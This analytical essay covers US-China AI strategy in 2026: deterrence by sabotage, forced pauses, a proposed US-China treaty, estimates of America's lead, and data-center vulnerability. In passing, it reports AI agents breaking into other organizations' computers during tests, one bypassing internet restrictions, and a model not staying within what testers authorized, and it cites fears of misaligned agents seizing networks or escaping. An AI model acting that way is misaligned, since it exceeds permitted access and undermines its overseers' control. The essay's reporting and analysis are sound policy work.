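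*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies whether the United States could convince other countries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It adds two difficulties to the commitment problem that a rising state faces. First, a penalty large enough to hold the United States to its word today may be trivial once AI has made the country far richer and stronger. Second, even if a rival fully trusts the current president, US intentions can change because new people take office or because power changes the people already there.

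Public promises are therefore weak, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking one. Patell and Guest look for measures that would make an attack on other states' sovereignty difficult or impossible. For example, developers could give their models a rule to respect other countries' sovereignty. Delaney suggests that a model with this rule could also block attempts to build a successor without it, but he doubts that the United States would accept such a strict constraint.

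Imperfect reassurance can be enough if the rival is already uncertain. Suppose China thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI could give any state total dominance, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get there first, and a 50 percent chance that it would then threaten China's survival. The chance of all three is 12.5 percent. If China would attack at anything above 10 percent, reassurance that lowered the last figure to 30 percent would prevent an attack, because the combined chance would fall to 7.5 percent.

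Hendrycks and Khoja say that states can't trust a rival with superintelligence and that American assurances wouldn't reassure Russia. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja don't consider whether a state could deliberately build such trust. A rival that wants a pause needs to combine threats with reassurance, because a leader has little reason to obey a threat if it expects an attack anyway.

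### When a forced pause would help

A forced pause gives the leader time for safety work, but how much of its lead it keeps depends on what the rival does. Suppose the leader is twelve months ahead and the threat makes it pause for a year. It loses the whole lead if the rival continues at full speed, but keeps all twelve months as a safety margin for later if the rival stops too. Delaney thinks China would probably provoke escalation if it attacked American projects while speeding up its own, and that it might well accept limits on itself if it were worried enough to attack. A weaker state such as Russia has less to offer, because stopping its own AI projects wouldn't reassure anyone much.

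How strong the threat must be also depends on whether the rival pauses too. Suppose an attack would set the leader back by eight months, and the chance of one is 50 percent if the leader continues and 10 percent if it pauses. Pausing then saves the leader 3.2 months on average. If the rival kept working, a six-month pause would shorten the lead by six months, so a leader that cared only about its lead would reject it. It might accept if it also valued the safety work. If the rival paused too, the lead wouldn't shrink, and even a weak threat could be enough.

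The threat also has to end when the leader complies. If the chance of attack during the pause were 30 percent instead of 10, pausing would save only 1.6 months. A rival that still feared the leader's chips and models might keep attacking or make further demands. The leader might also satisfy only part of the demand, as Iran did after 2003, when it apparently stopped designing weapons but later resumed enriching uranium. Both sides would need to agree in advance on what counted as stopping and how much capacity the leader could keep.

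A pause that also stopped safety research would waste much of the time it gained. This could happen by accident, since safety researchers may want to use many AI systems to study other AI systems. According to *Against racing to AGI*, OpenAI once planned to build an automated researcher to help align more powerful models. From outside, such a project could look like the recursion that is supposed to trigger an attack. Banning all such projects would be safer from the rival's point of view but would take away a promising research method. Inspectors could allow a fixed amount of computing power for safety work, but they would have to check how researchers used it, because a result that makes a model easier to control may also make it more capable.

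Finally, a leader could respond to the threat by hiding its work. Delaney writes that the United States might choose not to "(visibly) race", which leaves room for a secret project. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, as Parrack's estimate implies, a leader that secretly used a quarter of its computing power could still work at about half speed, making about six months of progress during a year of apparent pause. The secret project would probably also be less safe than a public one, since outside evaluators couldn't test its models and its researchers couldn't warn others about accidents. Arnold expects governments to also use false information to make themselves look further behind than they are.

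A forced pause therefore helps most when it has the terms of a treaty, so that both sides stop, both know what would restart the attacks, and inspectors can look for hidden work while safety researchers carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja largely agree, since they see the threat as a way to enforce agreements and to get suspicious states to accept verification in the first place.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published a detailed version of such a treaty in July 2026. *AI 2040: Plan A* describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

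*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) describes a plan in which the two countries would ban runaway intelligence explosions and spend about a decade working on alignment. Other countries with major AI programs or parts of the chip supply chain would join later. Each government would regulate its own companies and could check what the others were doing. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centers that governments could declare, and that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than ten billion dollars.

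By the square-root estimate, a hidden project with the remaining 1 percent would work at about a tenth of the speed of a project with all the world's AI computing power. This is much less dangerous than a leader that has hidden a quarter of its chips, provided that nobody discovers a far more efficient way to build AI. The plan tries to slow research on algorithms but would keep new ideas public. In the discussion after its announcement, one reader wanted to restrict publication instead and have Chinese officials and researchers constantly present in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones. Another reader objected that both governments would then know about any far more efficient method and could run it secretly.

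The plan includes a threat of sabotage called "mutually assured compute destruction". According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the plan would put Chinese data centers in Canada and American ones in Mongolia and deliberately leave them vulnerable, so that each country could destroy much of the other's computing power if the other cheated. This has some clear advantages over the basic form of MAIM. Both sides agree on the rules beforehand, both have something to lose, and neither has to bomb the other's homeland to enforce them.

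But it also means that each side could lose its data centers at any moment. Friedman points out that nuclear forces are stabilizing because they can survive an attack, whereas these data centers couldn't. During a false alarm, a government might seize or destroy the other side's machines before it lost its own. Nobody knows how quickly a side that cheated could gain a decisive advantage, a problem also raised by a reader of Forethought's critique of the plan. If it took only weeks, the other side would have to act on very little evidence.

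Friedman's main objection is about relative power. The plan would give China access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up, and eventually a place near the frontier. These concessions would attract Beijing, but they are the ones Washington is least likely to make. A deal that kept the United States far ahead would look to Beijing like containment. In his view, the plan wrongly assumes that a shared fear of disaster is enough to produce a bargain both sides would want to keep.

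Suppose Washington would sign a pause agreement only if it ended up at least six months ahead, and Beijing only if it ended up no more than three months behind. Inspectors could measure the gap, but no gap would satisfy both. A threat of sabotage might help by making the alternative to a deal worse, a possibility Friedman doesn't discuss. If Washington expected attacks to cut its lead to two months anyway, it might settle for three months. It might instead decide that it was being blackmailed and refuse to negotiate, which Wildeford and Delaney consider possible.

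Agreeing on the gap once wouldn't be enough, because technology and governments would change over the following decade. A LessWrong post, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, complains that the plan details how to make computing power visible but has no procedures for making decisions. The two governments would have to decide together when a model was safe enough, or when to let development speed up again. Those decisions would also affect their relative power, so each one could revive the original dispute.

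Friedman reports that the people who drafted the plan individually give it a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and that their analysis puts the chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 percent. If that risk were the same every year, it would be about 6 percent a year, and the agreement would work properly for an average of just over seven of its first ten years. That is far more time for safety work than a twelve-month lead would provide. But if the plan lets China catch up before the agreement fails, the United States will have no lead left, and both countries will have more computing power to race with.

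The monitoring isn't ready either. Friedman reports that, by the project's own assessment, many of the necessary systems don't exist yet and important work on them hasn't started or is behind schedule. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, is more hopeful. He describes workable ways to verify several kinds of agreement, but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices. He thinks research now could make later agreements cheaper and less risky for the countries that sign them.

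Friedman would start with narrower agreements, such as limited inspections of civilian data centers, shared tests for a few catastrophic capabilities, and concessions that either side could reverse. Neither government would have to settle the balance of power for the next decade. But these agreements would do less to slow AI, and a leading country that only partly trusted them would still have to keep some of its lead in reserve.

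## What AI companies and governments have done so far

How much of its lead the United States could keep in reserve depends on how far ahead it is now. Estimates range from almost nothing to about nine months, and most fall between four and eight months.

### How far ahead the United States is

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many standard tests (benchmarks) into one score for each AI model. By this measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Epoch AI also found that from January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were the equivalent of four months behind the best closed ones. The two figures measure different gaps, since some Chinese companies keep their best models closed, but people often confuse them because the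 strongest open-weight models this year have been Chinese.

Part of the difference comes from how generously Epoch AI defines catching up. It reruns its comparison many times on resampled test results and counts an open model as caught up with an older frontier model if it wins at least 5 percent of the time. If the open model had to have the higher score outright, the lag would be six months.

The choice of tests matters more, because developers can train their models to do well on public ones. By DeepSeek's own results, its V4 Pro model was about two months behind the American frontier in April 2026. CAISI (2026), which also used private tests, put the same model eight months behind. On a well-known public science test, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5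 scored 78 percent. CAISI's overall ratings imply that GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of tasks that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

CAISI reports a widening gap, while independent measures show a roughly constant one. The Decoder thinks CAISI, which is part of the US government, probably has a political agenda. But CAISI committed to its set of tests in advance, and people outside the government have also found that public tests overstate the abilities of the models that are behind. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* concludes that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

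The gap between open and closed models also depends on the kind of task. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did as well on short hacking tasks as closed models released four months before it. In a long simulated attack on a company's network, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. The gap had narrowed from six to 10 months for most of 2025, but AISI warns that open models may not match the big jump that closed ones made in April 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at six to seven months.

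| Measured by | Models that are behind | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, many tests, since 2023 | Chinese | 7 on average |
| Epoch AI, many tests, early 2026 | Open-weight | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| DeepSeek, its own choice of tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 2 |
| CAISI, public and private tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| AISI, hacking | Open-weight | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, hacking, October 2026 | Open-weight | 6 to 7 |

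The same model can look level with the frontier in one account and far behind it in another. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, practically matched Anthropic's most advanced model for a fraction of the price, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). But in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. In tests on 41 software flaws, it never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious kind of break-in, while the best American models did so 20 times.

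Stanford University's AI Index says the performance gap has "effectively closed", because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7 percent in March (Business Today, 2026). A gap of a few percent can still take months to close, so this figure doesn't necessarily contradict the other estimates. The gap may also be growing again. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that it could reach nine months because of export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation.

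Seven months seems a reasonable working estimate of the American lead over China. That is much shorter than the 12 to 24 months Anthropic wants, and shorter than the eight-month setback used in earlier examples. If an attack could delay the leader by eight months, an American government that refused to accept any risk of coming second would have no safety margin today.

### Why the true lead may be longer

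All these estimates compare models that companies have released or described. Epoch AI points out that the leading closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, business or competitive reasons. If American companies test a model for five months before releasing it and Chinese companies test for two, the real lead is three months longer than the gap between release dates.

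Caution can make a leader look less far ahead than it is. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't reliably stay within what its testers had authorized. A rival looking only at public models would have missed that progress. Missing it might make the rival less inclined to attack, but Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden progress also makes it harder for two competitors to trust each other to slow down.

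The estimates also look backward, measuring how long ago American models could do what Chinese models can do now. The lead is the time China would need to reach today's American level. The two are equal only if China advances as fast as the United States did, and it might not, because so much of its progress depends on following American companies. Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, happens on a very large scale. Anthropic says that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude models in three months, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

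If a Chinese developer lost access to American models and worked at half its present speed as a result, it would need fourteen months to close a seven-month gap. It could also find a cheaper training method that let it work much faster. Outsiders may not anticipate such an advance, as happened with the DeepSeek model of January 2025.

### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organizations' computers during tests, and both then stopped some of their work. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes OpenAI's August pauses, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes what Anthropic did. The Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's third and broadest pause in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

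| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training that prepares its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | Until it is confident in new safeguards |

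None of these pauses appears to have been a response to a rival's threat. Both companies said they paused because of how their own systems behaved, and the timing supports this explanation, since each pause came soon after a company had found a problem. Delaney points out that a government giving in to a foreign threat might say it was slowing down for safety. A company could do the same, but nobody has produced evidence of such a threat here.

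The August pauses also used up little of the American lead. Two weeks is about 7 percent of a seven-month lead, and the actual loss was smaller because OpenAI stopped only part of its work and its American competitors kept going. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

These pauses also differed from the one Aschenbrenner wants, in which a leader chooses to spend months on alignment research while its systems are still under control. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped because something had already gone wrong, and they used at least some of the time to fix their security. That is still safety work, and it shows that companies in a close race will sometimes stop. But it doesn't show that they would give up six months of a lead to study a problem that hadn't yet caused any trouble.

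The late September pause is harder to judge. It covered much more of OpenAI's work, and the company set a condition for ending it instead of a date. A condition makes sense if the aim is safety, since nobody knows in advance how long a repair will take. But a company with a short lead could use up its safety margin before meeting the condition.

### Amodei's essay and the lead over China

On 12 September, between OpenAI's August and late September pauses, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He said he had changed his mind about how urgent a slowdown was because AI was starting to speed up the development of its successors, and because the attacks by OpenAI's agents had shown what a more capable system might do. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thinks that within six to twelve months, misaligned agents could take over large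 computer networks and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

His plan starts with outside evaluators who would work inside each frontier company with the same sort of access as its employees. Agreements among companies and between governments would come afterward.

Amodei wants the democracies' lead over China to be as large as possible, because it limits how far they can slow down alone. He supports tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines, better protection against theft, and measures against distillation.

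Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for alignment work. If the United States delayed by twelve months and China didn't slow down at all, a seven-month American lead would become a five-month deficit. If half of China's speed came from following American companies, China would gain only six months, and the United States would finish one month ahead. A two-year delay would lose the lead in either case. So the plan works only if China also slows down or the American lead becomes much larger. Amodei estimates that serious danger is six to twelve months away, which leaves little time to build a larger lead.

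Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that any lead would be enough. People in Washington told her they wanted the United States to be further ahead so that it could feel comfortable with pacing, but nobody had a clear answer when she asked, "How far ahead is far ahead?" In her view, Americans keep finding new reasons to think China is about to win, even though tests keep showing it months behind. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips it lacks. Many Chinese researchers have gone home, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

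She has probably found the most immediate obstacle to using a lead for safety. A government that always wants to be a little further ahead has no safety margin, however large its lead and whether or not anyone threatens to attack. The United States could avoid this by deciding in advance how large a lead would be enough and what it would do once it had that lead.

### The replies

The heads of the other leading American companies responded politely to the essay. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to let in evaluators too, while Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." As Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes, neither endorsed the whole plan. Altman accepted the part that would delay his company least. Evaluators can check whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down, but OpenAI hadn't promised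 to develop its models at any particular speed.

Leavy (2026) criticized the plan in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, siding with Donald Trump, who had responded that "whoever wins AI wins". Bauschard (2026), another critic, accepted in *The Race to What?* that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asked how China would react if the United States got the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. Amodei's plan needs a good answer to this question, because the lead that gives American companies time to be careful could also make China want to stop them.

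The first public reaction from China wasn't encouraging. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, which saw the essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. A newspaper editorial is not a government decision, let alone a threat of sabotage. But a Chinese reader would understandably be suspicious of a plan that combines a request for restraint with tighter controls on China's chips, and in which the leader slows down only as far as it can without losing its lead.

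In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposes principles for AI legislation and lists steps that Anthropic has taken voluntarily. He also says that developers can change the chance of disaster by how they build AI, and rejects the idea that it is fixed. Tan's model and the moratorium model disagree about much the same thing. If Amodei is right, a leader makes everyone safer by staying in front, but only if it takes the time to be careful.

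### What the two governments agreed to

The American government has refused to slow down. In *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (September 2026), CBS News quotes Trump as saying the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. These measures don't limit how fast a company can develop its models. El Financiero found Beijing no more willing to slow down than Washington.

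After a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. The Chinese government calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Axios describes the agreement in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026).

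An incident channel could help prevent a war that neither side wanted. If a large American training run failed for no obvious reason, or American AI agents broke into a Chinese network on their own, each government could at least ask the other what had happened, though it would have to decide whether to believe the answer. The channel doesn't let either side check whether the other has paused, so it does little to solve the problem of verification.

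### Drones over data centers

In March 2026 Iran showed that a weaker state will attack an American technology company's data centers, at least when the United States is already bombing that state. Amazon's cloud division said Iranian drones had hit two of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates and that another had landed close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it (Fortune, 2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage. GDN Online's *Amazon cloud units data centres in Bahrain, UAE damaged in drone strikes* calls this the first time military action has disrupted a major American technology company's data center. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* reports that Iran struck several more times, with missiles as well as drones.

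On 30 April, two months after the first strikes, Amazon still expected repairs to take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). An outage of five months or more is therefore realistic, even when the weapons are fairly cheap and the owner is one of the richest companies in the world, though the fighting may have slowed these repairs. The data centers mostly served ordinary customers, and although Amazon lost part of its business in the region, the strikes don't seem to have delayed frontier AI development in the United States.

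The strikes also show how much can depend on a few buildings, since damage at three sites disrupted two entire regions of Amazon's cloud. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports analysts' view that the strikes signal a new kind of war, as AI becomes more important to strategy. That may be right, but a Chinese attack on a data center in Virginia or Texas would be a much bigger step, because it would start a war with a nuclear power. Iran was already at war and hit targets in small neighboring countries.

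An attack would also have to destroy most of the leader's computing power to erase a large lead. 80,000 Hours reports that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. If an attack destroyed half of it, the United States would still have eight times as much, and China would have to destroy about 94 percent to make the two equal. A rival could stop a large training run by hitting the one or two sites the run depended on, but the leader would have plenty of other chips to start again.

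China's own computing power depends heavily on foreign supply. About two thirds of it will come from American chips by the end of 2027, and Chinese companies rent much of their computing power from data centers abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. When the United States threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent. After an attack, the United States could try to cut China off from most of these chips without using force. China therefore has more to lose by committing sabotage than a state with its own chip supply would.

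### Sabotage that nobody has seen

There is no publicly confirmed case of a state sabotaging a frontier AI project. The publicly known incidents are mostly copying and smuggling by Chinese companies trying to catch up. The most effective deliberate delay so far has come from the leader's export controls, which slow its rival down. Export controls aren't sabotage in the sense used here, because they work through law rather than damage, but they affect the lead in much the same way.

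Covert sabotage might have happened without being noticed or reported, because training runs fail for many ordinary reasons and a company that discovered a saboteur might keep quiet. The means of sabotage are also spreading. In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed an entire simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so this doesn't mean that the model could break into OpenAI. However, a state doesn't need the best AI to attack whoever has it. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

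If there really has been no sabotage, the reason may be that China fears retaliation, doesn't expect superintelligence soon, or thinks it can catch up from seven months behind. It may also be that China hasn't yet faced the kind of provocation that Aschenbrenner and MAIM's supporters have in mind. No state has openly held a lead of a year or more and slowed down to use part of it for safety while its rival decided what to do. The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks and came from companies, so they provide almost no evidence of how China would respond to a long American pause, or to an American government that was clearly about to win.

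### What defense costs

Better security takes time as well as money. In August, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI was mainly worried about what Astra itself might do, but a leader that feared foreign hackers would have to make similar choices. Some measures would help with both problems, such as giving a training system almost no connection to the internet, which makes it harder for a model to escape or a spy to break in.

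Suppose a leading company stops work for two weeks to improve its security and then moves a tenth of its engineers to security for a year. If research slows in proportion to the number of engineers doing it, the move delays research by 1.2 months. With the two-week pause, the total delay is about 1.7 months, or a quarter of a seven-month lead. The actual delay might be shorter, because research also depends on chips, which the company would still have.

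Better security could still be worth the delay. With a seven-month lead and the prospect of an eight-month setback, the leader has no margin. If better security halved the setback to four months, the leader would have 1.3 months left for a pause, after subtracting the time its defenses take. That isn't much time for alignment research, but the defenses would keep protecting the company if its lead grew. With a twelve-month lead, they would raise its margin from four months to 6.3.

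Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy, which RAND published in 2026, relies on resilience. The name recalls nuclear planning, where a country that can ride out a first strike and still respond doesn't have to fire as soon as it thinks an attack is coming. An AI leader would similarly make sure that no single attack could do decisive harm. It could keep copies of its models in several places, spread its chips over more sites, and arrange spare power and parts in advance. Amazon's experience suggests that repairs may take months, so it helps to have another place to run the work in the meantime.

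If those preparations delayed the leader by one month and reduced the setback to two, a leader seven months ahead could pause for four. Spreading chips out hampers very large training runs, which work best when the chips are close together, and makes a pause harder for a rival to verify. But unlike racing to get out of the rival's reach, it doesn't require the leader to develop dangerous systems sooner.

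The leader would also benefit if its rival were more resilient. A rival that could protect its power grid, communications and nuclear forces would have less to fear from the leader's breakthrough, and so less reason to attack first. The United States might therefore benefit if China felt less vulnerable to American AI, although helping to make China feel that way would be politically difficult.

If the leader could ride out an attack and no longer feared one, it could spend the months of its lead on safety work or simply keep racing.
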